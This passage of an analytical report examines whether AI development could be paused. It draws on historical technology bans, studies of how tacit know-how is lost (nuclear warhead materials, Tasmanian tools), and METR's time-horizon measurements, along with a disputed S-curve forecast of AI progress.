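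*Human challenge trials* test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Ethics committees decide whether such a trial can go ahead. In the United States, these committees date from a 1974 law that followed scandals over medical experiments. In 2020 three academics proposed challenge trials to test COVID-19 vaccines faster (Freethink, *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?*). Nobody ran a COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks earlier trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives.

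Researchers do run such trials, however, which makes this a weaker example than it looks. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever, and as indispensable to developing a recent malaria vaccine. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports about 30 new ones a year, or 2 per cent of infectious disease trials. Ethics committees made the method rare and slow to use in an emergency, but did not stop it.

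*Heritable gene editing* changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants inherit. Many countries ban it, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned the work almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The incentive to defy these bans is modest so far, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos.

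Biological weapons are the case with the strongest law and the worst cheating. A 1925 treaty banned their use, and a 1972 convention banned developing or keeping them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and improved the weapons for about twenty years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. No country openly has biological weapons today.

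### Whether AI could be stopped in the same way

Heninger uses these cases to argue that governments could stop a frightening technology, including AI, while the rest of society carried on. The US nuclear power industry stalled under its regulations, but growth and invention continued in other industries. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no reactor begun from then on would be finished in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

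His argument relies on innovation being hard to move. In most fields it happens in a handful of places with the necessary money, trained people and legal system, and when regulation stifles one of these clusters, another country rarely picks up the work. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, for example, but the vaccines were less effective. Copying a working technology is far easier than inventing one, so he thinks governments have a better chance of preventing a technology than of containing it once it exists. He also thinks AI has convenient choke points for regulators. Only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, and training a leading model takes a lot of expensive, traceable hardware.

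Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She doubted that governments would agree on a pause, because each would gain so much by staying out or cheating. If only some countries stopped, she argued, the least cautious researchers would move their work to the others, perhaps just by renting computers there. Governments outside the agreement would invest more to get ahead. Enforcement would also get harder every year as hardware became cheaper.

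If a ban made training an advanced model ten times as expensive, and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Belrose assumes, the cost would return to its old level after about eight years. Better algorithms would shorten this. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that pace, the two trends together would cancel the ban's effect on cost in less than two years. Heninger replies that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent had left the field. He is probably right that progress would slow, but nobody knows by how much, and how long a ban would remain effective depends heavily on that.

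Matthew Barnett, another critic, has argued that an indefinite pause would eventually need a worldwide police state. According to Heninger, though, Barnett accepts that an ordinary regulatory ratchet might hold AI back for 50 years, and thinks that only a pause of something like a thousand years would require drastic measures. Heninger doubts that a police state would last that long either, because each generation has to persuade the next to keep it.

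The cases partly support both sides. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a determined government can break a ban for decades, and governments would have a stronger motive to build AI than they had to make anthrax. Data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, but AI Impacts notes that inspectors might struggle to tell whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine. Private incentives also differ, because much of the benefit of a nuclear plant is cleaner air, which nobody pays the owner for, while a company that builds a better AI model can sell access to it immediately.

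Heninger says most known global pauses have lasted about 50 years, but that number mainly reflects when they began. The convention on biological weapons dates from 1972, the ethics committees from 1974 and the halt in American reactor orders from the late 1970s, so none of them could have lasted much longer than 50 years when he wrote in 2023. Most were still in effect, which makes 50 years a minimum for the pauses that held. The figure also leaves out pauses that failed early.

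### How the cases came to be on the list

A bigger problem is that the cases come from a search for successful resistance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that someone seemed to have a strong reason to pursue and did not. By 2023, AI Impacts had investigated three of them (nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials) and named eleven more as plausible cases, including airships and nuclear explosions for digging canals. The list shows that people can resist a valuable technology, but it doesn't show how often they do. Heninger concedes that regulators leave most technologies alone.

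The value that people gave up is also uncertain. AI Impacts estimates that producing a fifth of American electricity from new reactors instead of coal would save $16 billion a year. This assumes that lighter regulation would cut costs sharply, which rests partly on South Korea's unaudited figures. If Koomey is right in the dispute over costs, the incentive to build the reactors was much smaller. The trillions in benefits from geoengineering would be spread across the whole world, and AI Impacts puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year.

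Adding some technologies that met serious opposition, whatever happened to them afterwards, gives a more mixed picture.

| Technology | Attempt to stop or restrict it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1963 treaty | The last was in 1980 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1968 treaty against their spread | Nine countries have them |
| Combining DNA from different species | Scientists' own moratorium, 1974 | Work resumed in 1975 under safety rules |
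| In vitro fertilisation | No US federal money for research from the mid-1970s | Private clinics spread it, with over ten million births worldwide |
| Genetically modified crops | Strict European rules from the late 1990s | Rare in Europe, common in the Americas |
| Making some viruses more dangerous for research | Pause in US funding, 2014 | Funding resumed in 2017, with new limits in 2025 |

Only the ban on above-ground tests came close to stopping the activity altogether, and that took 17 years. These six cases are also not a random sample.

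The eleven performance series that AI Impacts collected are a fairer test, because it did not choose them for having met opposition. One of the 18 plateaus in these series has an obvious regulatory cause. A television mast in North Dakota became the tallest structure in the world in 1963, and American regulators later adopted a presumption against masts over 2,000 feet, slightly less than that mast's height. One stop in 468 years of progress is a hazard rate of about 0.2 per cent a year, or a 2 per cent chance in ten years. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true ten-year chance could easily be as high as 11 per cent.

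The rate for technologies that frighten people must be higher than the rate for masts, bridges and tractors, but nobody seems to have measured it. To measure it, a researcher would have to list the technologies that alarmed people at the time, perhaps using old newspapers, before looking up what became of them.

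## How know-how is lost

After a government bans a technology or an investor gives up on it, the knowledge of how it works disappears gradually, as the people who have it retire or die without teaching anyone else.

Experts usually leave documents behind, but the documents hold only part of what they knew. The rest is *tacit knowledge*. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* uses a definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who describe it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and some of the skill in AI laboratories is probably tacit too. People learn such skills by working alongside someone who already has them.

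A skill is most at risk when few people have it, they have written little down, and no one practises it for a long time. A gap shorter than a full career can be enough. Suppose 20 workers know a process when production stops. Their ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65, they all retire at 65, and each year 5 per cent of those remaining leave for other jobs. After 25 years about two will be left (20 × 15/40 × 0.95²⁵), and after 40 years none.

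### Fogbank and other warhead materials

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank, which the weapons plants had to learn to make again.

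*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The factory had shut in the 1990s, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

NNSA anticipated the problem and planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, rehearse in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But it moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads in 2003, restored some of it a year later, and opened the factory about a year late. It dropped the substitute because the Navy wanted a material with a record in nuclear tests and because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again, even though it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme against assuming that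 "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An urgent effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped by a year, to September 2008.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's weapons journal, later explained the trouble. One of the original ingredients contained an impurity that the process needed, and modern purification removed it. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would not have been enough to reproduce the material.

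The delay cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million fixing Fogbank production, $23 million resuming work on the substitute, and $24 million keeping an assembly plant in Texas staffed while it waited. The total, which excludes the new factory, was about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2019) reports that NNSA had since solved the problem and finished the last W76 in December 2018. It gives the production gap as about 25 years, but the dates in the earlier audit suggest closer to 20.

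GAO also found that NNSA had lost the "recipes" for several specialised explosives. One of them, THKP, helps to open valves inside a warhead. It was only ever made at a plant in Ohio that closed in 1994, and the person who designed the process has died. By 2019 one small container was left, and four of the five warhead programmes then under way needed more. Sandia National Laboratories was trying to recreate the process.

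Restarting production of TATB, an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, was a bigger job. It cost about $13 million and added three and a half years to the schedule, partly because the supplier of the plastic that binds the explosive had changed the plastic's formula in 2000 to meet environmental rules. Staff told GAO that copying an old material exactly is nearly impossible because too many things, such as mixing speed and temperature, affect the result.

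Six years later, NNSA had still not fully recovered the skill. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), finished parts made with new TATB did not consistently meet requirements. The Army plant that makes the explosive could follow the written specification and still produce material that performed badly after another plant pressed it into shape. The specification may not be precise enough, which suggests that the old material had a useful property nobody wrote down.

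Four of NNSA's 11 main explosives supply chains needed a new process for some step because the agency did not understand the old one well. This had not yet delayed any warhead programme. It is less clear whether the next generation will have enough skilled people. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that the agency had collected estimates of the scientific staff it would need over 20 years, decided that the figures were unreliable, and left the analysis unfinished.

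### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them would have to do much of the inventing again, even with the physics in textbooks, which most people assume makes uninvention impossible. In *Knowing Machines*, an essay collection that includes a version of the argument, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

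Their best evidence is how badly leading physicists underestimated the work of building the first atomic bomb. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks and setting them off at the same instant all around a sphere.

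MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the country had about 50 to 70 good designers. Their computer programs had up to a million lines but left out important pieces of physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up.

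Nuclear weapons designers gained much of their know-how from tests. American designers averaged six test explosions for each new model, and the French needed up to 22, according to *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett 2013), a research paper by a US Air Force officer.

The Soviet and British programmes come closest to an experiment, because both tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet team had a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, the project's scientific leader, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. Britain had sent more than 20 scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British builders filled gaps in the explosive with PVC tape, and their bomb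 took five years.

These times are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries had to build an industry to make plutonium, which would have taken years even for people who knew exactly how to assemble a bomb. Britain was also short of money and skilled staff.

The Livermore laboratory in California avoids that problem, since it had American plutonium and uranium and full access to the documents at Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and one did not even knock down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was testing a new kind of bomb instead of copying a proven one, so inexperience was only part of the reason.

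MacKenzie concedes that foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which is awkward for the theory. (North Korea's first test, ten years after the book came out, was a partial failure.) He also gives three reasons not to push the argument too far:

- Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible.
- They could borrow skills from nuclear power stations and from makers of conventional explosives.
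- They might settle for something much cruder than any existing programme has wanted.

Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that South Africa took shortcuts of this kind to some extent.

An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s also counts against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium bomb design that the laboratory considered credible. But they never built it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble at the building stage.

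Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. He thinks a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. He also notes that equipment often takes over work that once required tacit skill. Copying DNA in a test tube used to depend on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it, so fewer people need the skill.

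So "uninvented" seems too strong. The historical record suggests a delay of several years for a state with good engineers, and longer for one without. That delay could still matter for disarmament, since MacKenzie thinks inspectors and intelligence agencies might notice a rebuilding effort before it succeeded. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, warns that a country that disarms while planning to rearm in a crisis may find weapons design "terribly hard to re-learn" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*). Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament last, governments would have to unravel the materials and institutions of the weapons complex as well as let tacit knowledge erode.

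MacKenzie and Spinardi also worried that a ban on testing might cause an accidental uninvention. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so a designer who was 30 then is now about 64. The laboratories have kept practising with simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and are now designing a new warhead, the W93. They still know how to design weapons, but nobody can check the younger designers' judgement against a full test.

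### How fast factories forget

Economists have measured a milder kind of forgetting in factories where production slows but does not stop. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them, and deliveries fell from 41 in 1974 to 8 in 1978 before recovering. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, as expected with practice, but rose when production slowed.

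The usual experience curve can't explain this, because the total number of aircraft built never goes down. Benkard let experience decay instead. If E is the firm's stock of experience and q the number of aircraft it builds in a month, then

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

where δ is the share of experience that survives each month. He estimated δ at about 0.96, which means that roughly 39 per cent of experience disappears in a year (1 − 0.96¹²). He put much of this down to turnover, since a plant that lays workers off or moves them to other jobs loses what they had learned.

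Forgetting also limits how much a factory can learn. At a steady rate of production, E settles at q/(1 − δ), or 25 months' output when δ is 0.96, regardless of how many aircraft the firm has built. At the 1974 rate Lockheed's experience would have levelled off at about 85 aircraft, and at the 1978 rate at about 17. If labour per aircraft falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, a common figure in aircraft manufacturing, each aircraft would take about 70 per cent more labour at the lower level than at the higher one. If production stopped, as it did when the Apollo lines closed, less than a tenth of the experience would remain after five years.

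Wartime American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, in about four years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-examined the records with better data and found that the yards lost experience much more slowly than *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) had estimated. The earlier paper put the loss at a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave only about 3 per cent after a year.

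| Estimate | Lost per month | Lost per year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 25% | 97% | 2 to 3 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 3.6–5.7% | 36–51% | 12 to 19 months |
| L-1011, Benkard | 4% | 39% | 17 months |

Thompson's and Benkard's figures agree fairly well, and I would trust them over the first estimate. But all three estimates measure productivity. Lockheed could still build an L-1011 in 1978, though it needed more hours to do it, so in this report's terms the forgetting was a reversal. It could become a loss if production stopped and the last people who could build the aircraft then left.

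### Tasmania and the number of learners

A society's skills might also decline even if people never stop practicing them, simply because too few people are learning. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed this explanation for what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had about 4,000 people, and Henrich counted only some 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians had hundreds of tools that the Tasmanians lacked. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania's older layers, but none from the last 3,500 years or so.

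In Henrich's model, all N learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, whose skill is z. Most end up less skilled than that person. Their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail. The distribution peaks at z − α, so α is how far a typical learner falls short, and it is larger for harder skills. The spread, β, is how much learners differ from one another. A large β makes it more likely that somebody, by luck or insight, will do better than the teacher.

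The chance that one learner's skill is below some level x is

exp(−e^(−(x − z + α)/β))

The chance that all N learners are below x is this expression to the power N. That turns out to be another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, but with its peak moved up by β ln N. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies βε above its peak, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The best of the N learners therefore has an average skill of z − α + β(ε + ln N). Subtracting z gives the change from one generation to the next:

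Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here z̄ is the population's average skill. It changes by the same amount as the best skill, because the best learner is always β ln N above the average.

Skill stays level when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

With α/β = 7, N* is e^6.42, or about 600 learners. With α/β = 9, it is e^8.42, or about 4,500. Each extra unit of α/β multiplies N* by e, about 2.7, so a slightly harder skill needs a much larger group to preserve it.

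| Number of learners | Change per generation, α/β = 7 | Change per generation, α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8β | −3.8β |
| 600 | about 0 | −2.0β |
| 1,000 | +0.5β | −1.5β |
| 4,500 | +2.0β | about 0 |
| 10,000 | +2.8β | +0.8β |

In a population of 4,000, people would keep improving at the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one. The harder skill would decline by only about 0.13β a generation, but this could go on for thousands of years. N counts only people who are learning the skill and can reach the best teacher, which on an island of scattered bands might be far fewer than 4,000. Rising seas could have pushed Tasmania below the threshold for some skills by cutting its people off from the mainland's much larger pool of teachers.

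### Challenges to the model

The formula depends on some strong assumptions, such as that learners can identify the best teacher and copy only that person. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, reran the model with weaker but equally reasonable assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy. Henrich's model largely held up, with some qualifications, but a related model that other researchers had used to explain the burst of new tools and art in the late Stone Age did not.

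How much extra people protect a skill depends a good deal on how skill is distributed among learners. With the long upper tail that Henrich assumes, going from 600 learners to 4,500 raises the best learner's expected skill by about 1.6 standard deviations. With an ordinary bell curve, the gain is only about 0.6.

Henrich treats a complex skill as one that learners tend to copy badly. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead used a definition from Herbert Simon, under which a thing is complex if it has many parts that interact in complicated ways. Under this definition, population size mattered much less. They also noted that the existing evidence can't show which definition is right, so the link between population and skill may come partly from how the modeller defines complexity.

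Experiments have given mixed results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 people made paper planes, trying to make them fly farther over successive "generations" of participants. Each participant could study planes from one, two or four people in the previous generation. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet the planes improved most clearly when participants saw only one. Fay and colleagues think that studying several planes overloaded people, so they copied less accurately. But learning from one to four people is very different from learning in a society of thousands, and paper planes are so easy to make that people are unlikely to forget how.

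An earlier experiment by Derex and colleagues (2013) supports Henrich. They had groups of 2 to 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the more complicated skill.

Evidence from real societies is also divided. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) replied in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find no link between population size and the number of tools. In some of them, the risk of going hungry is a better predictor.

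The most basic objection is that Tasmanians may not have lost much. Some of the mainland's tools probably spread there only after the sea had cut Tasmania off, so Tasmanians would never have had them. Bone points may have been useful mainly for making clothes from animal skins, which people needed less as the climate warmed after the Ice Age. The evidence that bone tools disappeared also comes from a limited number of sites. Tasmanians apparently stopped eating fish at about the same time, but hunting seals and gathering shellfish may have been a better use of their effort. Europeans may also have missed some of the islanders' tools, because they recorded them during decades when disease and violence were destroying Tasmanian society.

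I think Henrich's mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania is a poor test of it. Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill. A ratio of α/β = 9 would fit the Tasmanian case, but that fit isn't independent evidence for the value.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who taught these skills, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or their usual fishing spears. They badly needed these tools but went without them for about 40 years, until a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and taught them how to make the tools again.

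### How often lost skills come back

Nobody seems to have systematically counted lost skills. The cases below are a convenience sample that includes some of the most famous.

| Skill | Length of gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 25 years | Recovered a year late, with $69 million in extra costs |
| TATB explosive | Two decades or so | Production restarted for $13 million, with quality still uneven in 2025 |
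| THKP explosive | Since 1994 | Sandia was working on it in 2019 |
| Polar Inuit kayaks | About 40 years | Recovered from migrants |
| Roman concrete that sets under water | More than 1,000 years | Engineers developed equivalents from the 1750s |
| Patterned Damascus steel | About 200 years | Metallurgists reproduced the pattern in the 1990s |
| Making Stone Age flint tools | Thousands of years in industrial countries | Archaeologists taught themselves |
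| Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon | Since the Middle Ages | Nobody has recovered the recipe |
| Tasmanian bone tools | About 3,500 years | Not recovered before Europeans came, if it was a loss |

In six of the nine cases, people recovered the skill or found something that did the same job. Work on one was continuing, and in two the original skill never returned. Nobody can be sure that a recovered skill is the same as the old one. As MacKenzie notes, there is no way to tell whether modern archaeologists chip flint exactly as their ancestors did. For most purposes this doesn't matter. Armies have long had better incendiary weapons than Greek fire, which is one reason few people have tried hard to recover it.

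The time it took to recover a skill seems to depend mostly on whether anyone was trying. Fogbank and TATB took only years because NNSA had money, laboratories and old samples to test against, and knew that the material could be made. Roman concrete took more than a millennium, partly because hardly anyone was trying for most of that time. The known direct costs were small, at a few tens of millions of dollars in programmes costing billions. But those figures come from one wealthy government agency that lost individual materials while keeping the rest of its industry. A country that had lost the whole industry would have to spend much more.

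Lists of lost skills are biased in both directions. People notice a lost skill mainly when they want it back, which makes recovery look more common than it is, and skills that left no object or written mention can't be listed at all. But famous mysteries like Greek fire are listed because nobody has solved them, while thousands of forgotten factory processes are left out because something better replaced them.

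## Whether AI progress is already slowing

A hazard rate applies only to a trend that is still running, so a forecaster first has to check whether AI progress has already begun to slow. Most AI tests don't help much with this because they give percentage scores, which flatten as they near 100 whether or not the models keep improving.

The best-known way around the problem comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a person would need. This *time horizon* has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as long as models improve.

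### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds and others more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

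Each AI model then tries every task six to eight times. METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours. The values of h and β are those that best fit the results, with less weight given to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of a little over one hour.

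A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which AI models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success is not 50% on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that time-horizon figures above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks longer than that, and none of its tasks took more than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had done only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

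With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis change the estimates a lot. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. In another test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be flat enough to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

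Errors like these matter less for the trend, because many of them shift all the models in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human times in several ways and found that individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate. This possible bias remains untested.

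METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using its January 2026 task set, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023.

### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct claim that this trend is about to end. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for the 15 models that had led the field between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had rejected S-curves, saying that it saw no slowdown and that small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings.

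GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint of the fitted curve, when the curve had already passed half its ceiling. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which splits ability into two parts. The first is the base model, which learns by predicting text. The second is *reasoning*, which comes from extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The horizon h of a model released on date d is

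h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

B and R are both S-curves, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and R counts only for models with the reasoning training.

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. A logistic curve's growth rate equals its early rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling it has not yet reached, so it falls towards zero as the curve nears the ceiling. If reasoning starts growing quickly while base models are levelling off, the new growth replaces the old, and the product stays close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The line flattens permanently only when a curve levels off and no new one replaces it. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

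Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for a chain of identical S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. All the curves rise from the beginning, so growth slows each time one levels off. With three curves, the growth rate falls from about 3r to 2r to r and then to zero. METR's horizons instead grew faster after 2023. The second model can fit that speedup because reasoning is added late, but it then depends on reasoning being the last such addition. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that whether progress plateaus depends on whether another breakthrough of that size arrives, which their data cannot show.

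Their comparison of the two approaches is less convincing. They judged each curve by its average squared error in the horizon itself, which was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures make sense only if the horizon is measured in minutes, which gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. METR, however, fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one.

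The scale used to measure a curve's errors determines how much each model counts. Suppose one curve predicts a horizon of 20 seconds for a model whose actual horizon is 2 seconds, and another predicts 130 minutes for a model at 160 minutes. In squared minutes, the first miss adds 0.09 to the total error and the second adds 900. In squared logarithms, the first adds 5.3 and the second 0.04. The S-curve therefore came out ahead on a measure that gave almost no weight to models from before 2024, and that its own fitting procedure had minimised. The comparison was also in-sample, because it judged the curves on the same 15 points used to fit them.

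Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, without offering a rigorous one of their own.

### What later models did

The S-curve's prediction failed within weeks. METR had already estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at about five hours in December 2025. On 20 February 2026, fifteen days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected estimate of 12 hours was more than twice the curve's implied ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, so the scales differ somewhat, but even its lowest alternative estimate, 7 hours 11 minutes, is far above the curve. Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in a list of mistaken claims that a trend had ended.

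The two-part model's bend was not due until summer 2026, so its forecast up to early July was much the same as that of METR's original exponential, which it was meant to replace. Doubling GPT-5's August 2025 horizon every seven months gives about seven hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February, so both forecasts were too low.

People who expected fast progress also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, she no longer thought it plausible that the best models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

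METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that this progress is also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. At the original rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to only about ten hours by November 2026.

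Part of the drop in doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months may come from the new tasks, since METR has found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Even so, the doubling time would have to be nearly twice as long as reported to show any slowdown from the 2019–2025 average.

Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results show that models are weak at judgment, likely because training on answers a computer can check works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. METR has no earlier scores on these tasks, so nobody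 can say whether models are improving at them, or how quickly.

### Whether the scale itself is straight

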